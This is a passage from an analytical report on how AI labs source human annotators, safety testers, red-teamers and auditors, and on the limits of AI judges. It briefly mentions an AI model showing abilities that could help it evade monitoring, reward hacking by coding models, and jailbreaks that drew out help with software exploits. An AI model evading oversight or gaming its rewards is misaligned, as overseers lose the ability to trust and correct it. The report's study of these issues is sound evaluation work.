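A lab that lost its specialists could still test its next model with the questions it already had, but it would have more trouble testing the one after that, because tests become less useful as models improve. Astra scored about 56% on SecureBio's questions, compared with about 31% for an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI is considering dropping two of its four tests because they may have become too easy. To test for a higher level of danger, it has already replaced two biology tests with three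 new ones based on unpublished experiments by outside scientists.

### Why testers are hard to replace

Some of these tests depend on very few people. OpenAI compared Astra with the 80th percentile of expert scores. On the test that 12 scientists took, the 80th percentile lies between the third- and fourth-best scores. If two of the strongest scientists had been unavailable, it might have been several points lower. Replacements would need recent laboratory experience in the right field, and most people who have it already have jobs.

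Testers also need access that a lab can't safely give to strangers. OpenAI's red-teamers could see which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. SecureBio used a version of Astra that OpenAI had trained not to refuse dangerous biology questions. OpenAI shared its detailed weapons scenarios only with a few trusted outsiders. Katya started work for Mercor within hours of an offer, which is too fast for this kind of work. No lab has published how long its security checks take.

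The work can be distressing too. OpenAI's safety tests cover self-harm, gore and sexual content involving minors. Software can grade many of the answers, but people still have to write the policy, review disputed cases and check the software's grades. A lab that pushes a small team to cover for absent colleagues may lose more testers. This risk is plausible, but its size is unknown because there are no public figures on how many testers leave because of the strain.

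Labs also need comparable testers from one release to the next. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These results are comparable because the same company ran the same challenges on both models. Human red-teaming is harder to standardise, since a new team may find fewer problems only because it is less skilled.

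Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a serious flaw. An experienced team would find it 80% of the time and a new team 40% of the time. If the experienced team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If the new team finds nothing, the chance is still about 38%. The two reports would look the same in a system card. The four organisations that red-teamed Astra for OpenAI found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is reassuring mainly because they had practised on OpenAI's earlier models.

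### What a trial with 153 beginners required

Uplift trials are probably the hardest human tests to arrange. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI models help beginners with laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants had to be adults, have no more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques, and be available for the whole study.

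An ethics board approved the plan. The participants completed safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI, and a statistician then assigned them at random to one of two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They worked in a real biology laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Two coordinators collected the samples so that the judges wouldn't know which group had produced them.

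Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours of paid work in total, excluding staff time. Of the 153 participants, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions to meet the study's attendance standard.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a 90% chance would have required roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

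The trial still produced useful evidence. A later analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit was therefore unlikely, at least for those models and beginners. Models had already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, so a lab that relied on such tests alone could have overestimated how much its model helped beginners in practice.

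But the results were out of date when they appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and participants got access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it ended. Hong and colleagues published six months after that, in February 2026. Anthropic alone issued major system cards in February, April, June and September of that year. No lab could repeat a trial of this size for every model without releasing models much less often.

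Astra scored above the warning level on three of its four biology tests, so OpenAI assumed the worst and applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution. It noted that laboratory trials might later change its conclusion. This is a sensible way to manage without volunteers when it only means some extra filtering, but it would be much harder if assuming the worst meant not releasing the model.

### How much can automated red-teaming do?

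The supply of human testers may matter little if machines already do most of the testing. For jailbreaks, they probably do, measured by the number of attempts. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing for the model under attack. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $400,000, the same as 4,000 hours of human work at $100 an hour.

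The automated attacks also found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The four outside organisations reported no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. The comparison isn't quite fair to the human testers, because OpenAI's internal attackers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, and the outside organisations may have tested a version that OpenAI had already improved. Even so, a lab that lost all its human red-teamers could clearly still find many flaws.

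Automated tests are weaker when someone has to interpret the result, and two of Astra's results were at least partly misleading until experts checked them. In one of SecureBio's tests, a response from Astra got full marks on both criteria, but SecureBio's experts found potential problems that left it uncertain whether the plan would work. Astra also broke into a browser after 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version.

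People also decide which dangers to test for. Before choosing tests for more advanced biological dangers, OpenAI brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity experts for two days and asked 14 outside experts about the warning levels for the new tests. Once the tests exist, a lab can run them automatically for months. So the counter-argument is strong for repeated attacks on known dangers, but much weaker for new dangers and for trials that measure what people can do with a model's help.

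### Scale AI becomes an evaluator

Even fewer testers are independent of the labs. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale and the institute would develop the tests together. CDO Magazine's *US AI Safety Institute Partners with Scale AI on AI Model Testing* (2025) reported that the tests were optional for developers and covered areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. The arrangement therefore mostly concerned general ability rather than weapons knowledge.

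Scale already had a conflict of interest because it sold training data to companies whose models it might assess. Meta's investment four months later made the conflict worse. Google might reasonably hesitate to give an unreleased model to a company half owned by a competitor, and a good score for a Meta model would invite suspicion even if Scale had tested it honestly. The government renamed the institute CAISI in the same month as Meta's investment, according to Longterm Wiki.

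There is no public record of the US government ending Scale's role, or of a developer putting a model through the tests. Scale continued to seek this kind of work. In October 2025 it announced an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Scale AI, 2025), so at least one government evidently didn't consider Meta's stake disqualifying. Scale has also argued that outside evaluators should be the "backbone" of government testing.

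AI companies can fund a study without controlling it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by AI labs, was one of the two funders of the beginners' trial. Hong and colleagues consulted it about the design and gave it a seat on the advisory board, but it had no authority over how they ran the study. They also registered their main measure of success before the trial began, which made it harder for anyone to choose a more convenient one later. A test that a lab commissions privately for a system card may have none of these protections.

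### Six auditors by New Year's Eve

Demand for independent evaluators is about to rise. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published the ones listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

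| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own group to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring basic company rules for the safeguards into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping its promises |

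The six companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Four weeks is probably enough time for each company to sign a contract. It is less clear whether there are enough qualified people to do the audits, and nobody has published a count of them.

The exposure depends on what the auditors do. Large accounting and consulting firms already do work close to checking whether a company followed its own procedures, and they employ many people who could learn the rest. But checking whether a virology test measures danger requires specialists like SecureBio's. If all six auditors needed those specialists in the same months, they would compete for them with each other and with the labs, which need them to test their own releases.

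Barring organisations from auditing a lab they have worked for would make the shortage of auditors worse. OpenAI used at least five outside organisations to prepare or run tests of Astra, and as many as nine if the four unnamed red-teaming organisations are all separate from those five. The rule would exclude the organisations that know OpenAI's models best, but without it, some auditors would be reviewing their own earlier work. There are probably enough auditors for a review of procedures, but perhaps not for six thorough and independent technical audits at once.

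### Delay, narrower tests or weaker evidence?

A lab that loses its testers shortly before a release can wait for replacements, test less, or release the model with weaker evidence. There is no documented case of a lab delaying a model because it ran short of human testers. In the nearest example, which concerns security, OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra and similar models until it met new safety requirements, so a lab will sometimes accept delay for safety.

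Cases in which testing was narrowed are better documented. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how well Astra could control and conceal its reasoning, but couldn't complete the tests in which the model carries out longer tasks. The institute said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis, according to OpenAI's system card. It found that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring, but not whether the model could actually do so. OpenAI released Astra anyway, with additional monitoring.

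Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example of a release with weaker public evidence. Google made the model available in spring 2025 before publishing its model card, the company's version of a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release. When the card appeared, it lacked details of red-teaming. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that Google might not have finished its testing, or might have had a policy of holding back results until the full launch, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

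These cases show only how labs behave when evidence is incomplete, since neither began with a vendor's collapse or a shortage of annotators. Labs sometimes proceed even when the tests have become less informative. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described its conclusion about biological risk as "much less clear" than for previous models. Months earlier, thezvi had argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process for judging such risks was breaking down.

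If a major supplier of safety tests failed, labs would most likely have weaker evidence about the safety of their models. A lab could keep its release date by rerunning old questions, relying more on automated attacks and adding safeguards as a precaution. Delay would be more likely if release depended on the lost test and nobody else could run it. A missing safety test may be visible only as a shorter system card, whereas users may eventually notice the effects of a broken supply of preference data in a model's answers.

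## Can AI feedback, automated tasks or in-house staff replace the vendors?

A lab can try to rely less on vendors by having a model judge answers, training on tasks that software can score, or hiring annotators itself. The leading labs already do some of each, yet Mercor's revenue, nearly all of it from model makers, was higher in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### How a model judges an answer

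AI feedback is a preference judgement or grade that a model produces in place of a person. In the ibuprofen example, the lab gives a judge model the user's question, answers A and B, and a written principle, such as "prefer the answer a careful pharmacist would give". The judge picks the better answer, often after writing out its reasons. Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, so the lab asks again with the order reversed and can discard the verdict if it changes. If the label is kept, it is used to train the reward model, just as a person's would be.

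If the lab has a rubric, the judge grades one answer at a time against it, which avoids the problem with order.

The best-known early example of AI feedback is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022. A model produced the harmlessness labels by comparing answers using a short list of written principles, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong AI judges agreed with people on more than 80% of general chat comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other.

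AI judges are also much cheaper than human ones. The roughly 160,000 human judgements in NVIDIA's dataset would cost about $400,000 at American wages. Suppose a judge model reads 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) per comparison and sees every pair in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives an April 2026 list price for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at which all that reading would cost about $1,300. The judge's written reasons would cost extra, but labs are clearly not buying from vendors to save money.

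### Where AI judges match people

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on several kinds of comparison. In one, human experts had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. In another, one answer was objectively correct.

| Judge | Released | Agrees with people's preferences | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 85% | 96% |
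| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 85% | 96% |

In less than two years, the best AI judges gained about 30 points at recognising correct answers but only about 2 at predicting what people prefer. This may be partly because people disagree, so no judge can match everyone's preferences.

Even the 85% is a bit flattering, because two judges can agree by luck. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

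Chance-level agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.51 on preferences and 0.84 on correct answers. (With two equally likely choices, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70. The reported figure is lower probably because it includes pairs that people called a tie, which the 85% leaves out.)

Some researchers think AI judges already do as well as people. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that well-prompted AI judges agree with human raters at least as well as the raters agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. But that test used only ten pairs of reports, and the plausible range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%.

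He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found a flaw in many of these comparisons. Suppose six people rate a programmer's note about a change to some code. A typical study compares the AI with the median of all six ratings, but compares the people with one another individually. A median is steadier than any single person's rating, so the AI has an easier target. The researchers instead compared each person with the median of the others. On this fairer test, the best AI judges from three earlier studies of software texts all scored below people overall. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

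The AI judges still seemed to beat people on some of the items people disagreed on most. But when He and colleagues put a human rater in the AI's place for one set of texts, the human appeared to have the same advantage. Selecting items because certain raters disagreed on them makes those raters look less reliable than anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection.

AI judges do much better when a rubric spells out what to look for. *SecRespond* (2026) tested AI agents on responding to computer break-ins and graded them at detailed checkpoints. Scores from three AI judges and a human security expert had a correlation of 0.96, and they differed by no more than one point on 98% of checkpoints. Only one expert did the human grading, so the study doesn't measure how much experts disagree with each other. Even so, a lab with a rubric this clear probably doesn't need many people to apply it.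 The lab still needs someone to write the rubric, which is the work vendors now charge the most for.

### When the judges are wrong together

When one human rater is careless, other raters can outvote the mistakes. This works less well with AI judges because their errors are less independent. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025 and found that the larger, more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

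Suppose three judges each get 15% of comparisons wrong. A majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time if their errors are independent, but 15% of the time if they always make the same errors. In the second case, three matching verdicts look like strong evidence but are no stronger than one. Real judges fall somewhere between these two cases.

AI judges can also recognise their own text and score it higher, though later work suggests that they may simply score familiar text higher. *SecRespond* used detailed checkpoints and found little of this bias, but vaguer instructions probably leave more room for it.

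Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly doesn't expose its biases. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, when a fair judge would have chosen each position equally often. Swapping the order of the answers reveals this bias, but no equally simple test exists for a preference for confident language or a particular political view.

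AI feedback also creates a new supplier. A frontier lab can use its own model as the judge, but a smaller developer may rent one from a competitor, which can raise the price, withdraw the model or forbid its use in training rivals. Changing the judge can have the same effect as replacing the whole workforce at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had almost no position bias, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which a lab might switch to because it is cheaper, favoured answers in one position by 62 to 38.

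### Mixing people and AI

Labs can combine human and AI feedback. *Who Should We Listen to More* (2026) describes HyPER, a system that decides which comparisons to send to people and which to a model. It predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on each possible mixture, then picks the mixture with the best prediction. HyPER's creators tested it on reward models and on choosing the best of several answers, so it is unclear whether the benefit remains when a lab trains a chatbot on the result.

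The gains in training vary a lot, as the RLTHF experiments showed. A mixture has a more dependable advantage when a lab wants to measure people's preferences. Suppose people would choose a polished answer over a plain one in 52% of cases, but an AI judge chooses it in 60%. The lab has 10,000 AI judgements and can afford 500 human ones:

- With AI alone, the random error is only half a point, but the estimate is 8 points too high.
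- With people alone, the estimate is right on average, with a standard error of about 2.2 points.
- With both, people check 500 random pairs that the AI has also judged. The lab subtracts the average difference from the AI's 60%. If the two disagree on 15% of pairs, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points.

Without the AI, the lab would need about 800 human judgements to be as precise, so the AI saves nearly two fifths of the human work. An AI judge that disagreed with people less often would save more. But without the 500 human judgements, the lab would not know that its estimate was wrong.

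### Tasks that software can score

For some tasks, a training environment removes the need for a rater. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, the model gets a task and a set of actions, such as running code or clicking buttons in a copy of a spreadsheet program. It makes many attempts, a grader scores each one, and training makes the successful strategies more likely.

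Mathematics suits this method because a program can compare the model's answer with a known one. For code, the program runs tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a public project that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub. The project kept those that met several requirements, including having tests that failed before the change and passed afterwards, and ended up with 21,336 usable tasks. Software did the sorting, and a model wrote the installation instructions. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

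These tasks contain plenty of human judgement, but the labs didn't have to commission it, because programmers had already found the bugs, fixed them and written the tests for their own reasons. Few other professions have left such a large public record of problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Automatic scoring can still be wrong. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing real software bugs. A check of 138 of its problems found real faults in 59.4%, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Training on faulty tests could penalize a model for good code or reward it for bad code. Code that passes its tests can also be badly designed, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out.

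Models also find ways to score highly without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the software in which programmers had already fixed it. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality in an environment, and one founder said achieving it took many rounds of checking.

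Reward hacking is a bigger problem for advice. A program could check whether an answer about ibuprofen contains the words "blood pressure", but the model might then learn to add them to every answer about medicine. Tone and values are even harder to check. If someone asks whether to move a frail parent into a care home, no program can test the answer. The outcome would take years to appear, and people would still disagree about whether it was good. An environment can include an AI judge, but the lab then needs a rubric for the judge and a reason to trust it.

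### Who builds the environments?

People do much of the work of building non-coding environments. Kourabi and Patel report that contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify what earns a reward and sometimes grade the model's attempts. Someone may also have to solve a task without seeing the solution, to prove that it can be solved.

The work can be elaborate. 凤凰网's Chinese version of Dzieza's investigation describes teams of lawyers, bankers and consultants who role-played colleagues at invented companies and produced a hundred or more files each. One team's invented company was a mining business considering a move into data centres. One worker recalled doing this work for 16 hours a day. Another team then used the files to devise requests that a model couldn't handle.

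A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, according to estimates Barber and Denain collected, so 1,000 tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. A lab that wants to keep its training secret has to pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights as for a shared copy.

A lab that buys an environment, such as a copy of a website for about $20,000, is less vulnerable to the vendor's collapse because it can keep using the environment for later models. The tasks stop being useful sooner. One interviewee suggested that a lab might drop a task once its model succeeds about 70% of the time. The lab then needs harder tasks, which it may have to buy from the same experts.

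Mercor announced on 9 July 2026 that it would acquire Deeptune, a start-up that had copied hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. In *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, Foody (2026) divides a practice environment into the software, the tasks and the "verifiers" that check success. Deeptune builds the software, and Mercor's experts write the tasks and verifiers. Mercor didn't disclose the price. Lazarus reports that Foody had invested his own money in Deeptune three months earlier, largely because he already hoped to buy it.

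The deal suggests that Mercor doesn't expect environments to make its experts unnecessary, although it also protects the company if they do. Labs could have hired this environment builder separately, but it now belongs to one of their main suppliers of experts. In February, Mercor had also acquired Sepal AI, another maker of training data and environments, according to Orrick's *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026). Other builders remain, and Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new ones in January 2026. Most had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers, so they were even more exposed to losing a customer than Appen was.

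### Hiring the annotators directly

xAI has gone further than its rivals in employing its own annotators, whom it calls AI tutors. It has advertised for them since its launch, and in 2025 it offered $45 to $100 an hour. Between February and September of that year, it added about 700 people to the team.

On 12 September 2025, xAI emailed layoff notices to at least 500 of the team's roughly 1,500 members. They would be paid until their contracts ended or 30 November, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The company was cutting generalists and wanted specialists instead. The next day it promised to make its specialist team ten times larger, Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reported.

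The new policy didn't last long. In March 2026 xAI was recruiting bankers and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company had paused hiring specialists by 3 June. Less than a week later, xAI replaced the head of the team, which still included hundreds of experts.

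So an in-house workforce can be as unstable as a vendor's. But xAI chose when to make the cuts and could have kept anyone whose knowledge it needed, whereas a vendor's customer often doesn't know who those people are. No public evidence shows whether the layoffs made Grok, xAI's chatbot, better or worse.

Other labs seem to be combining their own teams with vendors. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building a human data team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and that it runs a private platform called Feather for contractors' work. OpenAI hired finance experts directly for Project Mercury, which an outside executive quoted by The Deep View saw as an attempt to reduce vendor risk. But eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* reports that OpenAI also worked with Handshake to collect files that contractors had produced in real jobs. Anthropic has advertised for people to build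 environments, and Kourabi and Patel estimate that it also buys from more than a dozen outside companies.

Keeping the work in-house gives a lab more control over instructions and exposes its secrets to fewer companies. It can also save money, but only if the staff stay busy. An expert who costs $90 an hour through a vendor might cost $60 an hour if the lab hired her directly. But if she has nothing to do for a third of her paid time, each useful hour costs $90 again, before adding the cost of recruiters, managers and software.

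Vendors can also add staff faster. One founder told Barber and Denain that vendors' main advantage is that "they have the guys". Mercor had about 5,000 people on a single Meta project at its peak, while xAI needed seven months to add 700. In-house teams therefore make most sense for steady, secret work, and vendors for sudden orders in unfamiliar subjects. That balance may be changing, since Barber and Denain heard that labs had recently moved substantially more work in-house.

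A lab can also train its models on the work of people it already employs for other reasons. In August 2026 Musk told staff at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, that Grok would train on internal company data, including their work (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*, 2026). That data could include many examples of rocket engineering but probably very few of good medical advice.

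### Is vendor growth the last phase?

Mercor's sales could mean that labs still need people, or that they are spending heavily now to record human expertise before they stop needing it. Revenue would be high in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

There is some evidence that the need is lasting. Recruiters were still offering lawyers $400 an hour in October. Mercor told investors in the summer that its annual rate of revenue would rise from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion by the end of the year, according to 茄子. It also maintains that experts remain irreplaceable in fields such as law. (Mercor would hardly tell investors otherwise. Foody also told Lazarus that every frontier lab had expanded its business with Mercor since the data breach, which is hard to square with Meta's pause.)

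Other signs point towards a decline. Huxiu reports that model developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to train models with and without a dataset to see whether it helps. They have also blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that labs relying on experts have a growing problem, because fewer people can find something to teach the models as they improve. Some companies are also trying to have models write the rubrics, though Kourabi and Patel found in January that labs still mostly used rubrics written by people.

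The most likely explanation is that demand rises and falls subject by subject. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that orders for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, while those for office work were growing quickly. This would make sense if labs stop paying for a skill once models have mastered it, then start paying for another. Vendors could then keep growing for years, but any one group of experts might have work for only a few months. Total demand could also easily fall if models began to master new subjects faster than labs found others worth paying for tasks in.

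### Does alignment still need people?

A lab could eventually train a model to program or do mathematics better with hardly any new human feedback, because the results can be checked without asking people, for example by running the code. But how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving user depends on what people want, or would want after thinking about it. An AI judge can predict their answer, but someone has to ask people to find out whether the prediction is right.

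An AI judge's errors matter most when a lab trains another model to score well with that judge. If the judge overvalues polished language, the new model's writing becomes more polished and its scores rise. A second AI judge may not reveal the problem, because models share many errors. Automated red-teaming can find more ways to break a rule, but it can't determine whether people would accept the rule.

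AI judges may also hide disagreement among people that a lab should know about. In *EuroExec* (2026), an AI judge's scores for answers about business decisions correlated more strongly with human scores than the human scores did with each other. But the judge rated the best models too highly and the worst too harshly, and it missed the variety of human opinion. A lab that relied on it might see a clear winner where people were nearly evenly divided.

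If people wrote down the principles once and let models apply them from then on, the work would need far fewer people. This works well for clear rules. But principles such as honesty and kindness sometimes conflict, and a new judge may settle those conflicts differently from the old one. As models gain new abilities, people will also face new questions that the old principles may not cover.

A better objection is that human feedback is a poor standard. Wu's participants often defended answers they had rejected, so not every hurried click should be treated as a statement of human values. That is a good reason to ask fewer people, with the right expertise and time to think, but it doesn't give a model a way to learn what people care about without asking them.

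Such a check could require fairly few human judgements. If an AI judge and people disagree on 15% of comparisons, about 1,600 random human judgements would measure the judge's overall bias to within about 2 percentage points. Doing this separately for 50 subjects would take 80,000 judgements, half as many as NVIDIA's dataset required. The lab would have to repeat at least some of them whenever it changed the judge. It would buy much less from vendors than it does now, but each judgement would matter more, because a mistake in the human sample could shift the correction that the lab applies to millions of AI labels.

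## What would make the supply more reliable, and at what cost?

Even a lab that relies mostly on AI judges needs a sample of human judgements to check them, and the sample is useful only if the lab knows whose judgement it reflects. Most measures that would protect this supply are ordinary good purchasing practices, and many are cheap compared with the roughly $1 billion a year that a leading lab spends on data. But no lab appears to have published a trial of any of them, so the evidence for them comes from experience elsewhere and from calculations.

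### Which safeguard for which failure?

| What goes wrong | Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor closes or loses the lab's trust | A second vendor that already does real work for the lab | Labs with several vendors reacted within days to the troubles at Scale and Mercor; no data on quality afterwards |
| A project stops and its workers scatter | Longer notice, with some guaranteed orders | Google Help contractors have 30 days' notice; no data on its effect |
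| Unwritten rules disappear with a team | The lab keeps the guidelines, past rulings and reference answers | NVIDIA wrote its own guidelines but has not described a change of vendor |
| A few specialists leave | A paid core of annotators | xAI employs annotators directly; no published comparison with vendors |
| Secrets leak | Separate confidential projects, plus security checks on vendors | Common in other industries; no results for annotation |
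| A vendor runs out of cash, or unpaid workers leave | Prompt payment | Arithmetic only |

Longer notice does little good if the client stops ordering work during the notice period, as Google did during Appen's 59 days. A guaranteed minimum payment would have helped more. Google's work earned Appen about $1.8 million a month after direct costs. If Google had kept paying that much for three months after its last order, it would have spent $5.4 million, or 6.5% of what it paid Appen in 2023. The money would have covered Appen's managers and offices, but keeping all the raters as well would have cost about $5 million more each month. A lab is unlikely to pay that much to a vendor it is leaving, but it might pay the vendor to keep part of the old team for a few weeks so that it can compare the new team's work with theirs.

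Prompt payment is much cheaper. If a lab pays a $5 million invoice after 15 days instead of 60, it loses about $31,000 in interest at 5% a year. The vendor, which may have spent $3.7 million on wages before receiving anything, gets its money 45 days sooner. The contract would also need to require the vendor to pay its workers promptly, since the vendor could otherwise keep the cash.

Keeping 20 specialists on retainer, each working five hours a week at $150 an hour, would cost $780,000 a year. Much of that would pay for work the lab needs anyway. The specialists could also answer new annotators' questions, and the lab would still have someone who remembered why it had decided hard cases as it did.

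The cheapest safeguard is probably a written record of how the old team settled hard cases, such as when an ibuprofen warning matters, and why. A new team can then follow the same rules from the first day. The lab should also own a set of tasks with reference answers, which it can hide among ordinary tasks to check the annotators. It has to replace these regularly because annotators start to recognise them.

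### Testing a new team against the old one

Suppose a lab is moving its medical comparisons to a new vendor. It first collects items with trusted answers. Three pharmacists might independently judge the ibuprofen pair, for example, and then discuss any disagreement. The old and new teams then label the same items under the same instructions, without seeing the trusted answers or each other's labels.

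If the old team matches the trusted answers on 75% of items and the new team on 70%, the lab has to decide whether the gap is real or just luck. With n items per team, the gap has a standard error of

√((0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / n) = √(0.3975 / n)

At 1,250 items, that is about 1.8 percentage points. A test at the 5% level counts a gap as real only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.5 points here. Two equally good teams would then cause a false alarm only one time in 20. If the new team really is 5 points worse, the measured gap will vary around 5 and will exceed 3.5 about 80% of the time. Statisticians call this 80% power. The same reasoning gives the number of items directly:

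n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 0.84 is there because a true gap must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

For general work, the cost below assumes 10 minutes per judgement at $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. For medical work, it assumes 20 minutes at $180 an hour, the highest platform median in the job board's December count.

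| Fall the lab wants to detect | Items per team | Pay for both teams, general work | Pay for both teams, medical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 65% | about 330 | $1,650 | $40,000 |
| 75% to 70% | about 1,250 | $6,250 | $150,000 |
| 75% to 73% | about 7,500 | $37,500 | $900,000 |

These sums cover only the workers' pay. A vendor that keeps a third of its revenue, as Mercor does, would charge 50% more. Paying three doctors per item for the trusted answers would add $225,000 to the 1,250-item medical test, bringing the total to $375,000. Testing 50 expert subjects at that rate would cost about $19 million, or 2% of a leading lab's annual spending on data.

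Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Each medical team needs about 417 hours of work, which would take twenty specialists about three and a half weeks at six hours a week each. A 30-day notice period would therefore leave less than a week to fix any problems found in the test.

The lab can often manage with fewer items, because an item that is hard for one team is usually hard for the other. If exactly one team is right on 20% of items, about 630 items are enough. The figure of 1,250 assumes that the teams' successes are unrelated, in which case exactly one team would be right on about 40% of items.

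But the lab needs more items when a small team judges them. When 25 people judge 50 items each, the test partly measures those people's habits. Even a correlation of 0.02 between judgements by the same person nearly doubles the number of items needed. Spreading the work over 125 people would mostly solve this problem, if the vendor has that many.

An overall score can also hide a serious change. The new team could be better at spotting factual errors and much worse at judging warnings, and still score 75%. With ten subjects of 125 items each, the lab could reliably detect only a fall of about 16 points or more in any one subject. It would also have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if it tested all ten at the 5% level. A passing score doesn't prove that nothing has changed, so the lab should read the disagreements as well as count them.

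If the new annotators keep ignoring the same kind of warning, they have probably understood the guidelines differently. Scattered mistakes suggest they are rushed or badly trained. Questions of taste may have no trusted answer, so the lab has to compare the two teams' votes and decide whose preferences it wants. It can then revise the instructions, test the new team on fresh items, and move perhaps a tenth of the work before the rest.

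All this requires the old team to still be available. If its vendor has collapsed, the lab can compare the new team with the old team's past record. If that record is long enough to establish the 75% reliably, about 610 new items are enough. But if the models' answers have become harder to judge since then, a lower score may not mean the new team is worse.

Twelve virologists can't label 1,250 items, so safety testing needs a smaller check. A lab could ask a new red team to attack an older model whose flaws the lab already knows. If the share of flaws found fell from 80% to 40%, a test with a little over 20 known flaws would usually detect the drop. The test would work badly if the flaws were already public, and it can't measure a team's ability to think of new kinds of attack.

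### What does a second vendor buy?

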